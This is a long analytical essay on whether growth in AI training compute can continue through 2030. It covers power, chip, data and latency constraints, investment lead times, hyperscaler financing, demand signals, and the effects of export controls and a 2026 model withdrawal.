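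Other data would have helped. While clock speed still showed no sign of slowing, the power use of processors was approaching what air cooling could handle, and the number of gate switches per clock cycle was approaching its practical minimum. For any steady trend, a forecaster can look for the quantities that support it and ask how close each is to its limit. For AI compute, these include the largest developers' share of the world's chips and the share of economic output that goes to data centers.

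The clock speed case also shows why it matters which measure a forecaster picks. Data Center Knowledge reports Borkar's view that multiple cores continued the trend in computing performance by other means. This was still uncertain in 2011, when the National Research Council warned that most software could not divide its work among many processors, and that growth in computing performance might end if this didn't change. AI training turned out to suit parallel hardware very well, because developers can split its arithmetic among thousands of chips. The end of faster clocks was therefore a minor obstacle for AI developers, although it did end the performance trend for programs that must run their steps in order.

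Substitution therefore depends on what users want from the thing being measured and whether the substitute is ready when the trend reaches its limit. Multicore chips were ready within a couple of years, while shale took decades. The same two factors apply to substitutes for scarce AI training data.

A trend can also end without reaching any physical limit. Engineers could build Concorde, and utilities could build more reactors, but too few customers would pay for the results. Estimates of what is technically possible would have missed both breaks. Similarly, there might be enough power and silicon to increase AI compute by another factor of 100, but growth could still stop well short of that if customers won't pay enough to cover the cost.

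## Engineering estimates of power, chip and data limits

Chip designers could predict the heat limit because they knew how much power processors used and how much heat air cooling could remove. Researchers make similar comparisons in studies of AI bottlenecks. They project how much of an input the trend will require, estimate how much suppliers could provide, and find the point where demand would exceed supply.

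### Why past data hardly reveal a ceiling

A forecaster can't avoid this work by looking for signs of the limit in the trend itself. In logistic growth, a standard model of growth toward a ceiling *K*, a quantity *x* grows at the rate

*r*(1 − *x*/*K*)

where *r* is the rate when *x* is very small. The table follows a quantity that would grow fourfold a year if it had no ceiling.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate as a share of *r* | Yearly growth factor | Years since reaching 1% |
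|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 3.9 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 75% | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.1 | 4.9 |

The growth rate is still 99% of its initial value when the quantity reaches 1% of the ceiling, but it falls to 50% only 3.3 years later, when the quantity reaches half the ceiling. Ordinary noise also hides the start of the slowdown. At 10% of the ceiling, the natural logarithm of the quantity rises by 1.25 a year instead of 1.39. That difference of 0.14 is less than half the typical yearly shock of 0.3 used earlier for training compute. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the ceiling from data outside the series, on power grids, chip factories and web pages.

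### The 2024 study

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year through 2030. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so six more years of growth would bring them to about 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible. It would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's.

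| Constraint | Basis of the supply estimate | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Growth of US data centers, minus non-AI uses | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | How much capacity is left for AI |
| Chips | Growth in chip packaging and memory production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Production keeps growing 30% to 100% a year |
| Data | Text, images, video and audio on the internet | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Images and video can replace text |
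| Latency | Minimum time for each step of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | How much data each step can usefully process |

A training run has to satisfy all four constraints at once. If each had an 80% chance of allowing a run and they were independent, the chance that all four allowed it would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. The constraints are probably not independent, since a boom in investment would expand both power and chip supply. Epoch AI's simulations included a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data center power and growth in chip production.

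Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. The middle of the power range on a logarithmic scale is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, exactly what the trend requires, so the central estimate left little margin.

### Power

The calculation of how much power a run would need starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and supporting equipment are included, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to save another factor of two, and training to last three times as long:

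5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

The run would therefore need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama did, or about 6 gigawatts (GW).

US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity, which would grow to about 90 GW by 2030 at 15% a year. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest developer controlled a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, it would have about 8 GW, slightly more than the run would need.

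The 30 GW left for AI is very sensitive to the growth rate of data center capacity because it is the difference between two larger numbers. Growth of 10% a year would leave about 12 GW for AI, while 20% would leave about 61 GW.

AI's power capacity has grown faster than the central estimate. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world total at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, the country had about 15 GW, more than twice what the 2024 calculation implied for that date. Some of the gap may come from different ways of counting capacity.

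In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. They assumed that training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year, then adjusted for more efficient chips and longer training runs. That left power demand growing up to 2.9-fold a year. The low end of the range continues the historical growth of 2.2-fold a year. The researchers projected demand without modeling supply in detail, and warned that the upper end might not be achievable.

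The EPRI range extends so high partly because the researchers expected training runs to lengthen more slowly than Epoch AI had assumed in 2024. Without the expected tripling in duration, the 2024 calculation gives about 17 GW instead of 6. A long run risks being out of date before it finishes, because a rival can start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, cites reports that frontier training had settled at around two months. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop lengthening, developers will have to add chips faster to stay on trend.

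The main power problem in the United States is now getting connected to the grid. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that the median new power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. In October 2025, data centers asking to join the main Texas grid would have needed 143.5 GW, more than the grid's record total demand of 85.9 GW. Such queues exaggerate future demand because developers often submit speculative or duplicate requests. Nationwide, developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests made since 2000.

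The delays affect AI companies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* that data centers in Northern Virginia face waits of up to seven years, and that large cloud companies can't get enough power for the chips they already own.

Companies can avoid the queue by generating their own power, but this is expensive. When xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on site. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that building and running gas plants would add about 20% to the cost of AI chips, rising to 40% by 2030 as each dollar of chips used more power. A company that already plans to spend billions on chips could probably afford that. But shortages of turbines and gas pipelines can limit this option.

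Developers can also spread a training run across several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. The sites must exchange model updates throughout training, but Epoch AI estimated that data links between them could support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing about 2.3-fold a year. That is near the low end of the growth that EPRI and Epoch AI projected for training. The connection problem has not yet kept the largest sites from growing at roughly the required rate.

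### Chips, packaging and memory

Epoch AI estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. Its central projection for 2030 was that one developer could use the equivalent of 100 million for training, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The range is wide mainly because future production growth is uncertain. Over six years, 30% annual growth multiplies yearly output by about 5, while 100% growth multiplies it by 64.

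An AI chip needs logic, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the data. Advanced packaging, which joins the two, was the tightest constraint in 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and Epoch AI cited projections of 33,000 to 35,000 by the end of 2024. Later estimates compiled by Epoch AI put TSMC's capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 by then and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, faster than the top of the 2024 range.

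As packaging capacity expanded, memory became the main shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the change to 2025 and projects that the memory shortage will last through 2027. Newer chips also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. According to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, SK Hynix, the leading supplier, had reportedly sold its entire 2026 production. The shortage is attracting investment that could end it. Customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, though these take time to build.

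Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. Further growth in their use of packaging and memory therefore depends on new capacity, while they can get more logic by outbidding makers of phones and computers. The most advanced logic may still be the next shortage, as AI chips move to a newer manufacturing process.

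This share is a useful warning sign because it can approach 100% while chip output is still growing rapidly. But forecasters should not count each shortage as a separate reduction in output, because the scarcest component limits production at any given time. If memory restricts output to half of what customers want, a simultaneous packaging shortage that would restrict it to 70% makes no further difference.

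### Latency

More chips can't speed up training indefinitely, because some steps have to happen in order. The model processes the training data in batches and is updated after each batch before it starts the next. Within each batch, the calculation also has to pass through the model's layers one after another.

Epoch AI considered a model with 700 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such a model would need about 14 quadrillion tokens of data, where a token is a word or part of a word. At 60 million tokens per batch, training would take about 230 million batches, so a nine-month run would have a tenth of a second for each. That is about the least time signals would need to pass through a model with so many layers. The run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times what the trend projects for 2030.

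The result depends on how large a batch can get before more data stops making each update much better. The 60-million-token figure is a rumored value for GPT-4. If useful batch sizes grow with the cube root of model size, the limit rises about tenfold. Slower communication between groups of chips would lower it. *AI in 2030* also did not find latency to be a clear obstacle before 2030, so this constraint gives little reason to lower a forecast for this decade.

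### Running out of text

To estimate how much data a training run needs, Epoch AI used the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 tokens of data per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For *D* tokens, the compute is therefore

6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3 *D*²

Compute grows with the square of the training data, so four times as much compute requires only twice as much data. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens. The square relationship also means that if an estimate of the data supply is ten times too high, the estimated largest possible run is a hundred times too high.

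In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026. In 2024 they revised the study and projected that training sets would reach the size of the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. They now counted much more text as usable because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as curated collections, and that models could learn from the same text several times.

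The 2024 bottleneck study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens. Its estimates ranged from 100 trillion for existing collections to 3,000 trillion with private data included. The largest known training set had 15 trillion tokens, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. If training sets doubled every year, they would reach 500 trillion in about five years, or around 2029. *AI in 2030* reports that they had been growing 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach it around the start of 2028.

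*AI in 2030* estimates that there are 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens of public text. If training datasets grow 2.7-fold a year, this tenfold uncertainty changes the date when the text runs out by only 2.3 years. Much of the text is also low quality. The filtering that produced FineWeb, a well-known dataset, removed about 85% of the source text. The prediction that developers will run short of new public text around the end of the decade therefore seems fairly solid. Whether that will slow AI depends on how good the substitutes are.

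#### Images and video

The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens, which adds about 400 trillion tokens to the supply. But its estimates of the tokens per image or second ranged from 2 to 290, so the addition could be from 40 trillion to 5,800 trillion.

It is also unclear whether a model learns as much from video as from an equivalent amount of text. Even a large supply of video might do little to improve a model's reasoning. *AI in 2030* notes that models were still arguably weaker with images than with text. Images and video clearly help with visual tasks, but they are unproven as a substitute for text for other tasks.

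#### Repeating the same data

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) estimates how much repetition leading models would need if developers had 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. Nesov expects models to use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Such models are more efficient, but they need far more data per active parameter than the Chinchilla rule suggests.

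| Year of model | Training compute (FLOP) | Ideal data (trillion tokens) | Shortfall | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 160 | None | 1 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 | 4.5-fold | 2.1 |
| 2030 | 10²⁹ | 2,000 | 10-fold | 3.1 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000 | 15-fold | 3.9 |

A tenfold shortfall needs only about three passes because Nesov assumes developers would use the remaining compute to make the model about three times larger than they otherwise would. Nesov considers this approach plausible for up to four or five passes, but bases this judgment on a loose reading of a paper from May 2026.

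Nesov estimates that with enough data, the 2028 model would have about 30 times the effective compute (compute adjusted for the more efficient design) of the 2026 model. Having to repeat data because of the shortage might reduce that to 20 times. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that running out of new data would make scaling less rewarding several years before it made scaling impossible.

#### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

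Models can also generate their own training data. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. It is estimated to have generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers.

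That is strong evidence that a small amount of human data can support a lot of training in some fields. It is weaker evidence for fields such as history or business strategy, where answers are hard to check. Another model can grade the answers, but its mistakes then affect the training. Epoch AI also cites early evidence that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. If so, developers would still need other data to teach it new ones.

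In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a developer who relied on synthetic data might use about as much compute to generate it as to train on it, which would double the total. A shortage of human text could therefore increase the demand for compute. Data exhaustion would slow the growth of compute only if substitutes for human text worked so poorly that developers no longer thought larger runs were worth the money. Results through 2026 suggest that this is unlikely for mathematics and programming, but they don't settle the question for other subjects.

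### The largest runs so far

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. When xAI released it in July 2025, this was nearly three times what the 2024 trend implied. By December 2026, the trend had risen to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice Grok 4's total.

This doesn't necessarily mean that growth has slowed, because developers now disclose little about their largest models. Nesov's estimate for the leading models of 2026 is also 1.3 × 10²⁷, exactly on trend. But Nesov inferred it from data center capacity, assuming that a developer used 300 megawatts of chips for three months, so it is partly an estimate of what developers could have done. When developers disclose too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its compute from its test scores, and such estimates can't be used to independently test whether compute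 drives the scores.

To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, or 3.5-fold a year from Nesov's estimate. Nesov expects leading models to pass that mark in 2031, about a year later than the 2024 trend implies.

### Feasible and likely

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated what developers could do if they spent hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not predict whether they would spend that much. A year later, *AI in 2030* called a continuation of present trends the most likely outcome. That forecast depends on investment, which the report describes as the largest uncertainty. It also assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop.

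The 2024 study assumed that one training run could use about 26% of the world's AI chips. *AI in 2030* estimates that the largest runs used about 2.5% of installed capacity. Epoch AI estimates that all of OpenAI's operations, including research and serving customers, used only 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. A run on the scale of the 2024 projection would require concentrating a much larger share of the world's chips on one model than developers have so far chosen to.

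The largest training run's share of installed compute could rise gradually. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the installed total grows 2.3-fold, and runs stay the same length, that share nearly doubles every year, from 2.5% to 26% in about three and a half years and to 72% in five. If the installed total triples every year instead, the share reaches only 19% after five years. Training on trend through 2030 is therefore much more plausible if total chip capacity grows faster than *AI in 2030* assumed.

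A flagship model's training compute can also fall below the trend without a shortage of power or data, because developers may prefer to use their chips in other ways. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, although it had more compute available. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* suggests that OpenAI could have scaled up GPT-5's training further but was under market pressure to release it sooner. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research still rose.

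The probability that a run is feasible is only an upper limit on the probability that it happens. If a forecaster thinks a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP has a 75% chance of being feasible by 2030, and that there is a 60% chance some developer would choose to do it if it were feasible, the forecaster's overall probability is 45%. The engineering studies mainly help estimate the probability that the run is feasible.

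## How investment and regulation have affected the growth of AI compute

The size of training runs also depends on what investors will fund and what governments will allow. In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that investors' caution would soon slow the growth of compute. Data from 2026 provide an early test of this prediction.

### Why larger projects might take longer

Edelman and Ho expect investors to scale up a developer's compute gradually, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see what each increase earns before paying for the next. They argue that a thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn.

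Small steps need not slow growth if each one is quick. But the lead time, which runs from planning a new AI model to deploying it, gets longer as projects get bigger. These are Edelman and Ho's estimates:

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
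| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investment rises about 10,000-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the lead time rises by four to five years, or about a year for every tenfold increase in investment.

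OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and Edelman and Ho estimated that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay the cluster until around 2035.

A simple calculation gives about the same delay. Each 2.2-fold step is 0.34 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it adds 0.34 years to the lead time. The first step then takes 1.34 years instead of one, the second takes 1.68, and the fifth takes 2.71. Together, the five steps take about ten years instead of five.

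That calculation assumes investors wait for each step to finish before starting the next. If they commit to every step on schedule, only the extra lead time of the last step delays the result. The table shows how late the fifth step would be in each case.

| Added lead time per tenfold increase | Investors wait for each step | Investors commit on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.1 years | 1.7 years |
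| 8 months | 3.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 4 months | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |

Whether investors wait therefore matters as much as how quickly lead times grow. Edelman and Ho had doubts about both. Investors might not need to wait if better tests of a model's economic value let them judge the returns before deployment. Builders can also work faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Edelman and Ho were inconsistent about the size of the effect. They used a year per tenfold increase in their main argument, but started from eight months when discussing their doubts and called four months plausible. They were confident only about the direction of the effect.

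The lead-time table also lists renting as sufficient only for projects under $30 million, as though developers had to build whatever larger projects use. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Chip factories also serve many customers, so a manufacturer can start building one before any single developer needs $300 billion worth of chips.

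### Growth since the forecast

OpenAI is the most direct comparison because Edelman and Ho based their 2.2-fold growth rate on its compute spending, which was about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. Another year at that rate gives $29 billion, and stretching the first step to 1.34 years lowers this to about $23 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

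Spending sped up when the argument implied it would slow. But this is a weak test of the lead-time mechanism, which adds only about four months to the first step and has most of its effect later.

Other measures of compute have grown at quite different rates:

| Series | Measured in | Period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | Computing power | 2023 | About 6-fold |
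| AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | Computing power | Since 2024 | About 2.5-fold |
| Largest single data center | Computing power | Since August 2024 | About 3.3-fold |
| OpenAI's compute | Computing power | 2024 and 2025 | About 4-fold |
| Anthropic's compute spending | Dollars | To late 2026 | About 4-fold |
| OpenAI's compute spending | Dollars | To late 2026 | About 3-fold |

Only worldwide chip sales clearly slowed, and they did so before Edelman and Ho made their forecast. Epoch AI attributes the sixfold growth of 2023 to a surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, led by Nvidia's new H100 chip, which makes 2023 a poor baseline. Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Sales of Google's TPU chips show no sign of slowing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that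 Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

Forecasts depend heavily on which years the trend is fitted to. An earlier fit by Epoch AI treated the years since 2022 as a single trend and found that total computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year. If new chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will eventually fall to that rate. Over four years, the faster rate gives a 119-fold increase and the slower one 39-fold.

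The computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Known plans called for 1.1 million in July 2026, but no listed site would beat that until October 2027. Two more sites would then raise the record to 3.7 million by January 2028, somewhat below the trend line's roughly 5 million. If builders keep to these plans, the record will stay flat for 15 months and then jump, and a forecaster could easily mistake the flat stretch for a break in the trend. Epoch AI's database is also incomplete, covering an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

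In 2025, Edelman and Ho expected one of those sites, Meta's Hyperion cluster, in late 2029 or 2030. According to the 2026 list, it will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents operating by January 2028. Builders often miss such dates, but the planned lead time for this site has shortened as the industry has grown.

Spending on AI compute can grow faster or slower than computing power because prices change. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute bill for July through September 2026 was nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of the recent increase reflects higher prices, since the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026 and Anthropic may have paid a large premium for Colossus. Over longer periods, computing power tends to grow faster than spending because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

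### Growing by taking a larger share

OpenAI's compute grew fourfold in 2025 while the world total tripled, so its share of the total grew by a third. A developer's compute can keep growing faster than the world total only while its share can still rise.

Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic, together about 18% of the roughly 16 million in operation. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI raises the share to about 38%. The table shows how long each group of labs could keep quadrupling its compute before it used every AI chip in the world.

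| Group | World total grows 3-fold a year | World total grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 5.9 years | 3.6 years |
| All five developers | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |

Growth would have to slow before then. The remaining chips run social media recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and many other services, and their users would demand higher prices to give them up. Some are in China, where American developers are unlikely to get them at any price.

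A developer that grows by taking a larger share of total AI compute also avoids long lead times, because it uses data centers that already exist or that someone else has started building. Lead times should therefore matter more once the largest developers run out of share to take, which could happen around the end of the decade or a few years earlier. A forecaster who sees fourfold growth at OpenAI needs to know how much of it came from taking a larger share.

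### Spending more than the cash coming in

Most of the money for new data centers has come from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Between mid-2023 and early 2026, their capital spending grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew about 23%. Epoch AI extended both trends and found that spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Fitting the trends from other starting dates moved the crossing to between the second and fourth quarters. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending had already passed cash flow by the second quarter.

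According to Epoch AI's trends, Oracle had already crossed by mid-2026 and Amazon was about to, but Microsoft would not until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its cash from operations rose 30%.

A profitable company can keep building after it runs out of spare cash. FactSet (2026) describes all five companies turning to debt, new shares and leases. Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone*. This shift gives lenders and shareholders more say over further growth. A company that has to borrow can't ignore a bad year for AI stocks as easily as one spending its own cash.

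Extrapolation has predicted this spending well so far. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The same trend gives $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. Wall Street analysts began the year expecting about $485 billion for 2026, but by July they had raised their forecast to about $730 billion, much closer to the trend. The analysts and Epoch AI may not count exactly the same spending.

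Anthropic's borrowing is a more direct test of whether investors will fund compute before they see returns. It announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program, much of it arranged before revenue surged in 2026. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPU chips and $15.2 billion for data centers to house them.

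Lenders are releasing the chip loan in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. Each stage depends on delivery of the chips that serve as collateral, so the money can be released before a finished model earns anything. This arrangement is much closer to the right-hand column of the delay table than to the left.

Broadcom also reduced the lenders' risk by promising to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centers. The largest portion backed by Broadcom pays 5.75% interest, while the portion without that backing, which is also repaid after the rest, pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for 2026 and 2027, but the guarantees come from companies that profit from the same boom. A fall in demand for AI could hurt Anthropic, its guarantors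 and the resale value of the chips at the same time.

If spending stopped growing, total compute would keep rising, but much more slowly. Spending growth of 70% a year and a 30% yearly gain in cost-effectiveness multiply to 2.2-fold annual growth in new computing power, close to the observed 2.5-fold. With flat spending, new computing power would grow by only 30% a year. If sales had grown 2.5-fold a year until then and no chips were retired, the world total would grow by 78% in the first year, 57% in the second and 47% in the third. That is a fourfold increase over three years, compared with nearly 16-fold on the old trend.

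### Signs of unmet demand

Investors have more reason to keep funding AI compute if customers want more of it than companies can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that Nvidia's newest chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a large open model, depending mainly on how much text each request contained. It put potential demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, and estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold.

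These ranges are too wide to determine when a shortage would begin. If demand was 4 billion tokens a second and long requests limited supply to 500 million, the shortage had already begun. If demand was 200 million and supply was 20 billion, demand would take more than four years to catch up.

The tenfold growth rate is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from counts of tokens that Google and other providers processed. If providers processed ten times as many tokens, they must have found the capacity, perhaps by using spare chips, smaller models or more efficient methods. The demand range rests on the assumption that every software engineer who uses AI daily would match the heavy use seen at Meta and Apple. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know which models handled the tokens and that price changes affected demand.

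Computing capacity for the most demanding AI work has since grown faster than the earlier estimate. *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks that require long requests, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Chip rental prices rose in 2026 even as companies installed record numbers of chips, which is evidence against a glut. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), published in April, the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand. Anthropic also cut usage limits at busy times, but usage limits alone are weaker evidence of a shortage. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that a customer on a flat monthly plan can use ten times as much computing without paying more, so a provider may need limits even when it has spare chips.

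Revenue shows how much of this demand customers will pay for. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Anthropic reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, well above its annualized compute spending of about $40 billion. OpenAI was earning over $40 billion a year and planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, so its revenue had to grow further to cover that spending. Anthropic's revenue is somewhat overstated relative to OpenAI's because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

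You and Bye offer two possible explanations for the surge. Coding agents may have become useful enough in late 2025 to cause a single burst of growth, as ChatGPT did in 2023, or each improvement in AI may open new markets, so that rapid growth continues. They note that revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, though the dates are too uncertain to show that growth slowed.

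Cloud companies are short of both cash and chips. They are spending more than they take in partly because customers want more computing power than the companies can supply. The two shortages together make a slowdown in 2027 less likely than the cash-flow figures alone suggest, but they also leave compute growth dependent on revenue continuing to rise very fast.

### Three ways a rule can affect a trend

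Regulation might delay a trend, reduce its growth rate or interrupt it temporarily. For a quantity that starts at 1 and grows fourfold a year, the differences are large:

| Effect of the rule | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Permanent six-month delay | 2 | 32 | 512 |
| Growth falls to threefold a year | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| Six-month halt, then full recovery | 2 | 64 | 1,024 |

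The lower growth rate looks like the mildest of the three restrictions after one year, but it is by far the most severe after five.

### Export controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and tightened the limits in October 2023. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2023, Nvidia sold about 85,000 of the A800 and H800 chips it had designed for China under the first rules, with the combined computing power of 66,000 H100s. A year later, Nvidia sold more than three times as many of their replacement, the H20, but those 274,000 chips had the combined computing power of only 41,000 H100s.

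China's AI compute continued to grow, but more slowly than the world's. The newsletter post *Weekly*, citing figures from The New York Times, puts Chinese companies' total at the equivalent of roughly 244,000 H100s at the beginning of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025. Their compute grew about 2.2-fold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for the world, so China's share fell by more than half in two years. Export controls seem to have reduced both the level of China's compute and its growth rate, but they may not be the only cause, since Chinese companies also spent less on data centers than American ones.

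The gap is easier to understand as a delay. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents planned for July 2026, Horinger has about 80,000, which was the world record in August 2024. By this measure Huawei is more than two years behind. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei reached about 130,000 in January 2026, roughly a year after the record passed that level.

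Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese data centers are. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best model with downloadable weights on its cybersecurity index, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026. On Epoch AI's general index, open models had trailed by about four months since January. Developers learn from one another's methods and published models, so chip restrictions can slow a country's compute growth much more than its progress on models. Forecasters who used the compute gap to predict the model gap would have overestimated the model gap.

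### Withdrawn models and mandatory waits

Restrictions on releasing a model affect a different trend from the growth of compute. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers lost access for 19 days until Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

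The withdrawal did not visibly slow the growth of compute. Anthropic's compute spending was on track for about $6 billion in the second quarter and reached nearly $10 billion in the third. Quarterly figures could easily hide a 19-day effect, and Anthropic probably had to pay for rented chips whether or not customers could use the models. Still, this looks like a temporary interruption, though growth would slow if the government imposed a similar delay on every new model.

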